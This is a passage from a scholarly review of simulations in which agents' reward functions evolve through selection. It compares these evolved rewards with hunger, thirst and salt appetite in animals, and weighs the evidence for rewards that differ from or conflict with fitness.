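Most of these searches changed the reward and kept the learning rule fixed, but in *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) kept the reward fixed and let evolution change how agents learn. Their agents have ten steps to reach a target on a flat surface. The rotation between what an agent sees and how it moves differs in each life, so every agent has to learn which way to go. At the end of each attempt, the agent receives a reward of 1 minus its distance from the target, and its fitness is the average of these rewards.

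Each agent is a neural network that learns in two ways. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second has no access to the reward and imitates neuromodulation, in which activity in one part of a brain changes the connections in another. Evolution can alter the strength of the first and the entire structure of the second.

Learning from reward appeared in generation 3 of the run that Arnold and colleagues examined most closely. The second mechanism began to help in generation 5, and from about generation 10 agents could learn something with it alone. After about generation 100 reward contributed less and less, and by the end of the run it no longer changed the network. The final agents scored above 0.9 within five attempts, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed more than 3,000 attempts to do well. The evolved agents first moved in similar directions whatever the target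 and then curved towards it, which suggests they used their first steps to discover the rotation.

Reward was still necessary to reach that point. When Arnold and colleagues removed reinforcement learning from the start, fitness stayed around zero for all 1,500 generations. When they removed the second mechanism instead, agents evolved to score about 0.7 after 50 attempts. Samuelson and Swinkels argued that improving an individual's beliefs is much harder for selection than adjusting its utility. The result without reinforcement learning fits that argument, and the main experiment suggests that learning from reward can make it possible for selection to improve beliefs.

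The experiment made this transition easier than it would be in nature. About half of the mutations to connection weights used what the parent had learned, either by moving the offspring's initial connections towards the parent's final ones or by fitting the second mechanism to reproduce the parent's learning. Animals have no known equivalent, and Arnold and colleagues call this biologically implausible. The environments also differed only in rotation, which a learner can detect in a few steps. If more things varied from life to life, a learner with so many built-in assumptions would be wrong more often, and reward would probably stay useful for longer.

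Even so, the result limits what we can infer from behaviour. An agent could inherit connections that send it towards water whenever it is thirsty. It would need no reward for drinking, but an observer could easily mistake it for an agent that had evolved one.

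## Populations that breed and die without a set fitness function

In nearly all the experiments so far, a researcher chose the score that counted as fitness. Natural selection has no such score, so some researchers get closer to it by simulating populations of agents that eat, age, breed and die. Each newborn inherits a slightly altered copy of a parent's reward function, and a reward function spreads if the agents that have it leave many offspring. Fitness is then the number of descendants an agent leaves, which the researchers don't need to calculate.

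The researcher still sets the rules for energy, birth and death, and these rules determine which behaviour leaves descendants. Conflicts in outcome are also harder to detect. On the hungry-thirsty grid, Singh and colleagues could test two reward functions separately and count the meals. In a breeding population, the number of offspring that agents with a given reward function have also depends on what the other agents do. A proper test would put agents with different reward functions into one population and see whose descendants take over.

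### Early models

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave each agent two neural networks and let evolution set the starting connections of both. One network chose actions, and learning changed it during life. The other evaluated the results and trained the first. It stayed the same for life, so it worked much like an inherited reward function.

Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that this evaluation was fairly simple. The evaluating network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determined which agents bred and which died. Evolution only had to make the network's evaluation rise with health and energy.

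Batali and Grundy simulated agents that received a coded description of a small artificial world, but no information about which parts of it affected fitness. In some of these worlds, the agents evolved fairly accurate evaluations. The evaluations were also systematically distorted, but these distortions often improved behaviour, so the evaluations differed from fitness without working against it. However, Batali and Grundy wrote the fitness function themselves, so their simulations do not show what happens without one.

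*Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, 2001) describes agents that have motivations but no reward. The agents lived on a line of 900 cells where patches of grass appeared at random. An agent could rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and it died when its energy ran out. Agents did not learn, so all their behaviour was inherited.

Some populations had two built-in motivation signals. The food signal was zero when the agent's energy was at or above an optimal level, and rose in proportion to any shortfall. The mating signal rose with energy and reached its maximum at half the optimal level. An agent at a quarter of the optimal level therefore had a food signal of 0.75 and a mating signal of 0.5.

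At first these signals had no effect, because the connections leading from them had zero strength. The connections then evolved to suppress mating when energy was low. This saved a lot of energy, since an attempt to mate used 20 times as much energy as resting, and a child received as much energy as its parents got from five meals. At an intermediate supply of grass, the population with the signals survived and the one without them died out. With a tenth of that supply, both died out. With ten times as much, both survived, and the population with the signals grew larger.

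This shows that a signal of bodily need can be useful, but not how one evolves, because Burtsev and colleagues supplied the formulas for both signals. Agents without the signals could not sense their own energy. None of the agents has a reward function, so the model contains nothing that could differ from fitness in form or conflict with it in outcome, as this report uses those terms.

### Rewards for food and movement

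Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, combined inherited rewards with learning. Their agents are discs that push themselves around a walled, flat world with two motors and eat food by touching it with their front. Life follows these rules:

- A food item adds 1 to the agent's energy. Each step costs 0.001, plus 0.00002 times the strength of the motor output. Kanagawa and Doya estimate that an agent has to eat about once every 500 to 1,000 steps.
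- On every step the agent may die. The risk falls as its energy rises and grows exponentially with age.
- On every step the agent may produce a child without a mate. The chance rises with its energy, up to a ceiling of 0.0004. The child appears nearby, if there is room, and takes 40 percent of the parent's energy.

The birth rule here does not let agents choose whether to breed. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) note that where mating is an action like any other, an agent can learn not to mate, and its learning then works against evolution. The birth rule excludes this conflict in outcome, which would be severe.

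The reward on each step is

r = w_food n + 0.01 w_act |a|

where n is the number of food items the agent has just eaten, |a| is the strength of its motor output, and w_food and w_act are the weights it inherited. The factor of 0.01 is there because an agent moves on every step but seldom eats. The formula contains nothing about offspring. It does not include energy either, so food is equally rewarding to a starving agent and a full one, and it is a separate question whether such a reward counts as hunger.

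A child inherits both weights, with random changes, but nothing its parent learned. It starts life with a random neural network and has to learn to forage. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times with different random numbers. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero.

Among the last 5,000 agents in each of the five runs, almost all food weights were positive, and most were above 4. Movement weights were strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in the other three.

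Kanagawa and Doya show that mutation alone would first leave the weights near zero and then scatter them in all directions, so the bias towards positive food weights indicates selection. The food weights came out positive in all five runs, which would happen only one time in 32 if chance decided the sign. The size of the weights is much weaker evidence. The random changes come from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, which gives mostly small changes and occasionally a huge one. The scales of such changes add up, so after 350 generations the total change has a scale of 7. Without selection, about two thirds of lineages would end up with a weight more than 4 away from zero, half of them positive and half negative, if we ignore the limits of −10 and 10 that Kanagawa and Doya set.

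By the same calculation, the strongly positive movement weights in two runs could easily be due to chance. The slightly negative weights are harder to explain by chance, because few lineages would stay so close to zero.

The reward for food differs in form from fitness, which counts only descendants, but there is no sign that the two conflict. The reward for movement might conflict with fitness. Moving uses energy, and Kanagawa and Doya were surprised to find a positive weight because it can make agents too active and inefficient at foraging. They suggest that it helps newborns, which have not yet eaten and would otherwise have no reason to move, but may hamper adults that already know how to forage. If the benefit to newborns outweighs the harm to adults, there is no conflict. The experiment cannot settle this because the two kinds of movement weight evolved in separate runs and never competed.

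Kanagawa and Doya did not score the agents, but they tuned the world so that populations survived. At the settings they chose, the population died out in none of ten test runs. When they raised the basic energy use per step from 0.001 to 0.0015, it died out in three of ten runs, and at 0.002 in nine of ten. When they doubled the energy used for movement, every population died out.

### When food is easy to find

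Kanagawa and Doya repeated the experiment in a smaller and a larger world with the same food supply. In the larger world, the evolved rewards resembled the originals, with slightly lower movement weights. In the smaller world, where food was denser, food weights were slightly positive but rarely large, and movement weights showed no clear tendency. Almost nothing evolved when food always appeared near the centre. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection is weaker when food is easy to get.

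Weak selection cannot be the whole explanation, because mutation would still have scattered the weights. Agents with plenty of food also lived much longer, and the world had room for only 200 of them, so there were fewer births and fewer mutations in the same number of steps. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of generations could separate the two explanations.

In another version, the food moved from corner to corner, and movement weights were mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya argue that learning matters more when food moves, and that this favours rewards that save energy. The evidence that moving the food made a difference is weak, because movement weights were already negative in three of the five original runs. Even if the two worlds did not differ, a split at least this uneven would occur 44 percent of the time.

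### Poor food and poison

Natural rewards also have to distinguish good food from bad. Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food that agents could tell from the first by sight, and gave it its own reward weight. In one experiment, it provided 0.2 units of energy instead of 1. In the other, it was poison that drained the agent's energy. The paper gives this loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another.

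Weights for normal food were strongly positive in both experiments. Weights for poor food ranged from clearly negative to positive, although eating it always adds energy. Weights for poison were positive in most runs.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a dislike of poor food can be useful because it makes agents prioritize normal food. The reward would then differ from fitness in form but still raise it. Chance explains the dislike at least as well. The world held at most 90 normal items and 30 poor ones, so poor food made up only about 6 percent of the available energy, and selection on its reward weight must have been weak.

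The reward for poison is a better candidate for a conflict in outcome, because these agents need energy to survive and breed, and poison reduces it. Still, the harm from liking poison was limited. There was room for 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate everything it met would still gain about 0.6 units of energy per item on average. A newborn may also learn to eat sooner if everything edible is rewarding. Showing a conflict would require adding agents with a zero or negative weight for poison to the evolved population and checking whether they left more descendants. Kanagawa and Doya did not report such a test.

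### Fear of predators

In a later study, Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let two species evolve together. Prey eat food items that appear at random, and predators eat prey by touching them with their mouths. A predator gains 60 percent of its victim's energy. Both species inherit four reward weights:

r = w_eat n + 0.01 w_act m + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_pred s_pred

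Here n is the number of items or prey eaten, m is movement strength as a fraction of its maximum, and s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in range to 1 for contact. A negative w_pred in prey works like fear. If it is −20 and a predator is at closeness 0.5, the prey loses 1 unit of reward on every step. It can stop the loss by fleeing, but also just by looking away, because it sees only what is in front of it.

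Kanagawa and Doya again ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, which gave roughly 480 generations of prey and about 50 of predators. Reward weights for eating became positive in both species. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, and in the other two, most evolved a positive one. Prey in those two runs also had strongly positive weights for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have protected these prey and made individual fear less necessary.

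The evidence is mixed on whether attraction to predators conflicts with fitness. Every run contained both fearful and attracted prey. In the run that Kanagawa and Doya examined most closely, the population split into two lineages after about five million steps. One was mostly attracted to predators and kept to larger groups. Members of the other, fearful lineage were more often alone and turned away from predators more strongly. The fearful lineage was smaller at first but overtook the attracted one between eight and nine million steps.

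This result comes close to the competition test that the other results lack. By the end of the run, agents with a different reward function were leaving more descendants than the agents attracted to predators in the same population, which suggests that the attraction conflicted with fitness. But the attracted lineage had done well for millions of steps, and Kanagawa and Doya think that each strategy may do better when the other is common. The lineages also differed in how much they liked company, so fear alone may not explain the result.

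In the two runs where most prey were attracted to predators, the predators evolved hardly any reward for seeing prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the predators needed one less because the prey came to them. If so, the form of the predators' reward depended on the prey's rewards.

Giving predators wider mouths made hunting easier, and prey then evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for each other. When the food supply rose from 0.4 to 0.6 items per step, the average number of predators grew from 18.5 to 25.4 and the number of prey fell from 375 to 342. In the world with the most food, most prey were attracted to predators, even though predators were more numerous there. However, one species or the other often died out in that world, so Kanagawa and Doya based this result on only the 5 of 13 runs in which both lasted.

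### Predators that disliked eating

On average, predators with the widest mouths evolved negative reward weights for eating. A predator cannot live or breed without eating, so these weights seem to clearly conflict with fitness. Kanagawa and Doya propose that the negative weights may prevent overhunting. In one additional run, the predators' weights for eating and for seeing prey were high just before the prey population collapsed, and the predators then died out.

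The problem with this explanation is that restraint benefits all the predators, but only the one that holds back gets less prey as a result. A greedy predator in a restrained population would eat more and leave more offspring, at least for a while. In the only surviving run where the weight for eating was positive, the number of predators in fact rose greatly. Restraint could still spread if predators mostly compete with their own relatives for nearby prey, but Kanagawa and Doya did not test this.

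One simpler explanation is that Kanagawa and Doya left the extinct run out of their results. If greedy populations tend to die out, the surviving runs will contain too many restrained ones. Another is chance, which has a large influence in a population of about 22 predators over some 50 generations. Selection may also have little to act on, because a predator with a very wide mouth may catch prey by bumping into them, whatever its reward for eating. A negative weight for eating may therefore reduce an individual's number of offspring, or it may have little effect on it.

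### Pitfalls that agents liked

Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls to test whether any danger would produce fear. An agent that hit a pitfall lost 10 units of energy, as much as ten food items provide. The agents could see pitfalls and inherited a reward weight for being close to one.

This weight became positive in all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya report, although we would expect it to become negative. Many agents died close to pitfalls, at least in the run for which the researchers mapped the deaths.

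Kanagawa and Doya think the reason is that food accumulated around the pitfalls. New food appeared at random places, and food in dangerous places presumably stayed uneaten for longer. A visible pitfall was therefore a good sign that food was near. Agents that foraged well could survive an occasional collision, and some survived three or four.

The design of the reward function probably contributed too. It had terms for eating, movement, closeness to pitfalls and closeness to other agents, but none for losing energy, so agents could not learn from the reward that hitting a pitfall was bad. Food was common near pitfalls, but touching them was harmful, and a single weight on closeness had to account for both. A negative weight would have kept agents away from the food as well as the danger. With a separate penalty for damage, agents might have learned to feed beside pitfalls without falling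 in.

The liking for pitfalls clearly differs from fitness in form, since a pitfall never adds energy. Like the reward for relieving thirst on the grid, it favours something that leads to food. Given the reward features available, it probably does not conflict with fitness in outcome. Agents without this liking would have avoided some collisions but might have found less food, and the agreement between runs suggests that the liking helped overall. No agents without it competed with the others under controlled conditions, so this is an inference. The populations in two further runs died out, and Kanagawa and Doya do not report which weights had evolved in them.

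Kanagawa and Doya conclude that hunting predators play a special role in the evolution of fear, but their experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Unlike the predators, the pitfalls did not move or multiply, seldom killed at once, and had food around them. Any of these differences could explain the lack of fear of pitfalls. Removing the food near pitfalls, or making the pitfalls deadly, would show which of them matters.

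### Selection, drift and a handful of runs

Drift, a change in inherited traits due to chance rather than selection, is a serious alternative explanation for many of these results because there are so few runs. The agents in one run are relatives and share most of their history, so five runs of 5,000 agents each provide little more than five independent observations on a question such as whether the movement weight is positive.

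Inheritance from a single parent makes this worse, because an agent gets all its weights together. If a lineage spreads because of a good food weight, its movement weight spreads too, even if that weight is useless or slightly harmful. The strong liking for movement in two of the early runs could have spread this way.

Mutations were also larger in the predator study. By a rough calculation, 480 generations of mutation without selection would typically move a weight up or down by 15 or 20. Most of the fearful prey in the closely studied run had weights between −40 and 0 for predators, so the size of these weights is weak evidence of how useful fear was. The differences in behaviour between the two lineages, and the growth of one as the other declined, are better evidence.

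Agreement between runs is weak evidence when there are only a few. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) reports three runs with small robots whose designers had set by hand a weight for how strongly hunger drives exploration. Evolution lowered this weight from 0.6 to 0.48, −0.19 and 0.13. Another weight, which started at zero, rose in two runs and fell in the third. Three runs will agree on the direction of a change by chance a quarter of the time, so when researchers track several weights, some are likely to change in the same direction in every run by chance. The lower hunger weight is therefore only a hint that the designers had set it too high.

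By this standard, the reward for food is the most secure result in Kanagawa and Doya's studies. It was positive in all five original runs and stayed strongly positive when they added poor food or poison. The liking for pitfalls is the next most secure. The results on poor food, poison and the predators' dislike of eating are much less certain.

### A reward built to match fitness

One can avoid these uncertainties by not letting the reward evolve. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a reward that follows fitness directly. They argue that evolution has no fixed reward function to settle on, because good behaviour depends on the other agents, which are also changing.

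The predator study gives this argument some support. The numbers of predators and prey rose and fell over about a million steps, or roughly 50 generations of prey, so the danger kept changing while selection acted on fear. The argument applies less well to food, which every agent needs whatever the others do. The reward for food was also much steadier in Kanagawa and Doya's experiments.

Abrantes and colleagues reward an agent on each step by

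r = Σ k(i, j)

where the sum runs over all living agents j, including agent i itself, and k(i, j) is the proportion of their genes that i and j share. An agent with three living clones and no other relatives gets 4 on each step. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will exist after its death, with later copies counting for less. It therefore has a reason to care what happens to its family when it is gone.

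They tested this on a grid where agents gather food, attack each other and breed. In one version, five families of identical agents competed. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone, then to gather enough food to breed, and then to spare their relatives. In the fourth stage, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on half of their stored food.

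This last behaviour shortened lives but made families larger. When Abrantes and colleagues prevented one family's members from attacking each other, the family did worse in the long run. The behaviour conflicts with fitness if fitness is measured by how long agents live, but not if it is measured by copies of their genes.

Even here, a reward that differed from fitness in form was useful. To speed up learning, Abrantes and colleagues sometimes replaced the count of relatives with the food that relatives collected, weighted by kinship, which they call the "sugary" reward. When a family gathers too little food, this reward changes at once, while the count of relatives changes only after some members starve. The same four stages appeared with both rewards, but families learned more slowly and less evenly with the count of relatives. Robson similarly argued that animals learn faster from meals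 than from offspring.

The exact reward also did well in a contest, where families that learned from it drove out families whose behaviour came from a standard evolutionary algorithm. That algorithm evolved the agents' behaviour directly, with no learning from reward, so the contest does not show that a reward built to match fitness is better than an evolved one.

It is not obvious which quantity a reward for fitness should measure. Suppose a gene has an equal chance of tripling its numbers or disappearing in each generation. Its expected number of copies grows by half every generation, yet it is almost certain to die out soon. Abrantes and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that future work reward the growth rate of gene copies instead of their number. They also admit that their reward is possible only in a simulation, because an animal cannot know how many copies of its genes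 exist, let alone how many will exist after its death.

### Rewards that change from mother to child

A change in the world can make a useful reward function harmful, as in Metoyer's puzzles. Bailey (2025) studied this in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, using simulated creatures called Ents, which eat plants, find mates and die of hunger, injury or old age. They initially received rewards of 0.3 per unit of food eaten, 1 for producing a child and 0.3 for picking up a coin, and a penalty of 1 for dying early. The coins were useless, and collecting them took time and energy.

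This did no harm when there were few coins around. When Bailey kept the rewards fixed and dropped 50 or more coins every ten seconds, every population died out. The Ents spent so much time on coins that they neglected food and mating.

Bailey then let the rewards change between generations. Each Ent inherits from its mother a weight for each reward and an expectation of how much of that reward it will have collected by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, she compares what she has collected with what she expected. If she has collected more, her child inherits a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation, and if she has collected less, both are slightly lower. The weights do not change during an Ent's life, and the penalty for pain never changes.

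This rule works without referring to survival because Ents that waste less time on coins have more children. These mothers have collected fewer coins than expected, so they pass on lower weights for coins.

Bailey tested the rule by steadily increasing the supply of coins, at a slower and a faster rate:

| What could change | Survived, slower increase | Survived, faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
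| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, by learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

When the reward for coins stayed the same, learning made populations last longer, but they still died out. In the surviving populations whose bodies did not evolve, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, while the weights for food and children hardly changed. The Ents still picked up coins that lay close by but no longer gave up food or mates for them.

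Bailey's fixed reward for coins is the clearest conflict in outcome between reward and fitness in these population studies, because he compared it with another reward scheme under the same conditions. However, he set this reward by hand rather than letting it evolve, and then changed the world so that the reward became deadly. When he started a population with almost no reward for coins and introduced coins later, the reward weight for coins stayed near zero.

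When coins gave the Ents energy and made them more likely to breed, the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1, the weight for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or lower, and all 12 populations survived. This difference in form fits a world where coins supply energy. When coins were mildly poisonous, their weight fell to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. When the poison was stronger and the supply increased faster, all 12 died out before their rewards had changed enough.

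The rule differs from natural selection in two ways. A mother's experience determines the direction in which her child's weights change, whereas mutations are random. All Ents also share one neural network, which learns from the rewards of the whole population. A child's low weight for coins therefore only slightly affects its own behaviour, and Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

These differences make the experiment's implications for animals uncertain. In Kanagawa and Doya's populations, reward weights changed by random mutation alone. Bailey included no such populations, so we do not know whether ordinary selection would have removed the taste for coins in time.

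## Comparison with hunger, thirst and other drives in animals

A drive such as hunger depends on what the body lacks, whereas a taste makes something rewarding whatever the state of the body, as when someone enjoys dessert after a full meal. A drive fades as the animal makes up the shortage, and it changes the value of things as soon as the body's state changes, even if the animal has never been in that state before. By this standard, an evolved reward for food or water is a drive only if it has both of these properties.

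### Thirst that ends before the blood changes

When an animal loses water, its blood becomes more concentrated. Neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain region that lacks the usual blood-brain barrier, detect this and make the animal thirsty. In the textbook account, drinking returns the blood to its normal concentration, and the neurons then stop firing.

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded thirst neurons in mice, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The neurons were highly active after a night without water. When the mice could drink again, the neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and dropped sharply within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when their activity returned to its normal level. Yet five minutes after water became available, the concentration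 of the mice's blood had not changed.

The neurons also control drinking. When Zimmerman and colleagues silenced them with light, mice that had gone without water overnight did not drink. The mice started drinking an average of about two minutes after the light went off. Silencing the same neurons did not make hungry mice eat less.

Thirst therefore depends on a deficit and fades with drinking, but it fades before the blood changes, based on a prediction of the water's effect. Neither seeing water nor licking an empty bottle quieted the neurons. Salty water at first quieted them as fast as fresh water, but the effect reversed after about a minute, probably because of a signal from the gullet or stomach. A piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth also quieted them. Without the prediction, an animal would keep drinking until its blood changed and would drink far too much, but the prediction can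 be wrong when something merely feels like water.

Hunger works differently from thirst. The neurons that promote hunger shut off at the sight and smell of food, before a mouse eats, according to the Kavli Foundation's *New Understanding of Thirst Emerges from Brain Study*. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* helps explain why the mouse eats anyway. If an experimenter stimulates hunger neurons and then stops, the mouse still eats more. Stimulating thirst neurons for an hour before water arrives has no such effect, although stimulating them while water is available makes a mouse lick about 500 times, compared with three times for controls.

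Stimulating thirst neurons is also negatively reinforcing, which means animals learn to do what ends the stimulation. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* suggests that thirst may be an unpleasant state that motivates mice to find water. Similarly, the reward function that Singh and colleagues found on the grid lowers a hungry agent's reward for as long as it is thirsty and gives no direct reward for drinking.

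### A salt cue that became attractive overnight

Food is more pleasant to a hungry animal, and warmth to a cold one. Psychologists call this alliesthesia. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits Frederick Toates with the idea that cues for food or warmth change in value as the food or warmth does. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue's value can change before the animal has experienced the new bodily state.

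Twelve rats were trained with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever, together with a sound, signalled that salt water was about to flow into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. Another signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

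Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state these laboratory rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not rise, and they still ignored the third lever. After several days with free access to salt, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

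The kind of learning the grid agents use does not predict this result. A value function stores how good a cue has turned out to be, and this cue had always led to something bad. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward-Bases* that such a learner would keep avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt in its new state and found it good. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted salt, not only that it predicted something unpleasant.

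Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model in which the state of the body adds log κ to the remembered reward. In the training state κ is 1, so the remembered reward stays the same. If the remembered reward is −1 and a lack of sodium raises κ to 10, the total becomes about 1.3. Addition matters because multiplying −1 by 10 would only make it more negative. κ also has to be specific to salt, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too.

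Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and combines them according to current need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the amount of salt that a cue predicts, and m₁ the current need for salt. If m₁ changes from negative to positive, the cue becomes attractive at once, without new learning. Recordings from a monkey's dopamine neurons partly support the model, since some neurons responded more to cues for juice and others more to cues for banana. However, most showed a mixture of the two, whereas the simplest version of the model separates them cleanly.

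The reward signal for salt also changes sign when rats need sodium. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, tasting salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below normal, but after sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

Animals do not always adjust so quickly. In earlier experiments, rats with a new appetite for salt did not perform actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge think the immediate change requires a distinct cue, such as the lever, that can itself become attractive. An animal may therefore have a drive but still need experience before it knows how to satisfy it.

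### Reward as a fall in distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine Hull's idea of drive reduction with modern reinforcement learning. They describe the body by a list of quantities, H, such as its water and energy, each with an ideal level or set point. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points:

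D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of one quantity, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m control the shape of the function. With both at 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(H_t) − D(H_t+1)

Suppose that an animal drinks four units of water. The reward depends on its state beforehand:

| Water short by | Energy short by | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
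|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The same drink is less rewarding to an animal that is also hungry, and is punishing once the animal has enough water. But when water is the only need, each of the four units brings the same reward of 1 until the animal reaches the set point. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m so that the reward shrinks as the deficit does. With n at 4 and m at 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit, so four successive units bring rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a fifth brings −1. This also makes the animal avoid risk, because two certain units bring a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or none brings 8 on average.

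Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal maximising this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Nothing the animal does can change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. If γ is 1, that sum no longer affects the total, and every route to the set point, however dangerous, earns the same reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future. But their suggestion depends on their choice of reward, because an animal punished at every moment in proportion to its deficit would protect its body without discounting.

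By the formula, their theory's reward for reducing the drive is equivalent to a penalty of (1 − γ)D on every step, apart from the fixed amount D₀. With γ at 0.99, the evolved thirst penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a drive of 4 when the agent is thirsty and 0 when it is not. As long as the agent is hungry, which it nearly always is, the two rewards rank finished policies the same way, though agents might learn from them at different speeds.

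Adding learning to drive reduction solves some of the problems with Hull's theory. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up before they had a deficit to correct. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced its total deviation from the set point.

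The theory also separates reward from satiation. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste to estimate what a food or drink will do for the body, and calculates reward from this estimate. In their model, satiation depends only on the water that enters the body. The later recordings of thirst neurons are evidence against this claim about satiation, since signals from the mouth quieted thirst long before the blood changed.

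### Where the set points come from

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review later work on the theory. Researchers have combined it with neural networks that handle images and continuous movement, and have used it to control a real robot. Others have applied it to the appetite for salt, cocaine addiction and the loss of pleasure in depression. Evidence is also growing that signals about the body's state reach the dopamine system.

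In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin wrote that their theory covered only rewards with a regulatory system in the body, which excluded social rewards and novelty. Yoshida and colleagues go further, citing evidence for a brain circuit that regulates social contact in a similar way and a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. The evidence for the circuit is a good reason to extend the theory to social contact. Extending it to money is riskier, because if any goal can be a set point, the theory can fit almost any behaviour.

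Keramati and Gutkin leave the set points and the shape of the drive to evolution, but they do not model that process. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, fills part of the gap by deriving reward from the chance of staying alive. The chance of surviving many steps is a product of the chances at each step, and logarithms turn a product into a sum, which a reinforcement learner can maximise. The reward at each step is therefore the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. (Maximising this sum is not quite the same as maximising survival, but it raises a lower bound on it.)

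In Yoshida's simulation, an agent with battery level E survives the next step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000) if it has not eaten a harmful object. Its reward is then the logarithm of that probability, −(E − 60)²/1000. This is a homeostatic penalty with a set point of 60, derived entirely from the survival curve. At a battery level of 40, for example, the agent has a 67 percent chance of surviving the step and receives a reward of −0.4. However, Yoshida wrote the survival curve by hand, and survival is only part of fitness. Keramati and Gutkin note that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young.

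Hamidi and Deacon question whether one number can represent drives. They argue that an animal has to keep each bodily quantity within its lethal limits, which is different from minimising a total. An animal that must find food while keeping its risk of death below some limit might do best by foraging on a random half of occasions. An animal maximising a single reward never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well. The argument is sound for a strict limit on risk, but selection may not impose one, since it favours risky foraging whenever the extra offspring outweigh the deaths.

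### How the evolved rewards compare

The rewards that evolved in simulations meet the criteria for a drive to very different degrees:

| Evolved reward | Depends on a bodily deficit? | Fades with satiation? | Changes value at once in a new bodily state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst penalty on the grid | Yes, but thirst is on or off | Yes, after one drink | The reward changes, but learned values do not |
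| Reward for food in breeding populations | No | No | No |
| Reward for actions not taken lately | No | Yes, and it recovers with time | No bodily state is involved |

The thirst penalty is the closest to a drive, although the agent cannot be slightly thirsty or drink too much. The agent also responds differently from an animal when it first becomes thirsty. If an agent on the grid spent the first half of its life without becoming thirsty, its reward would fall as soon as thirst came, because the inherited function penalizes thirst. But the agent keeps separate value estimates for thirsty and non-thirsty states, so it would have learned nothing about the thirsty ones and would have to search for water that it had passed hundreds of times.

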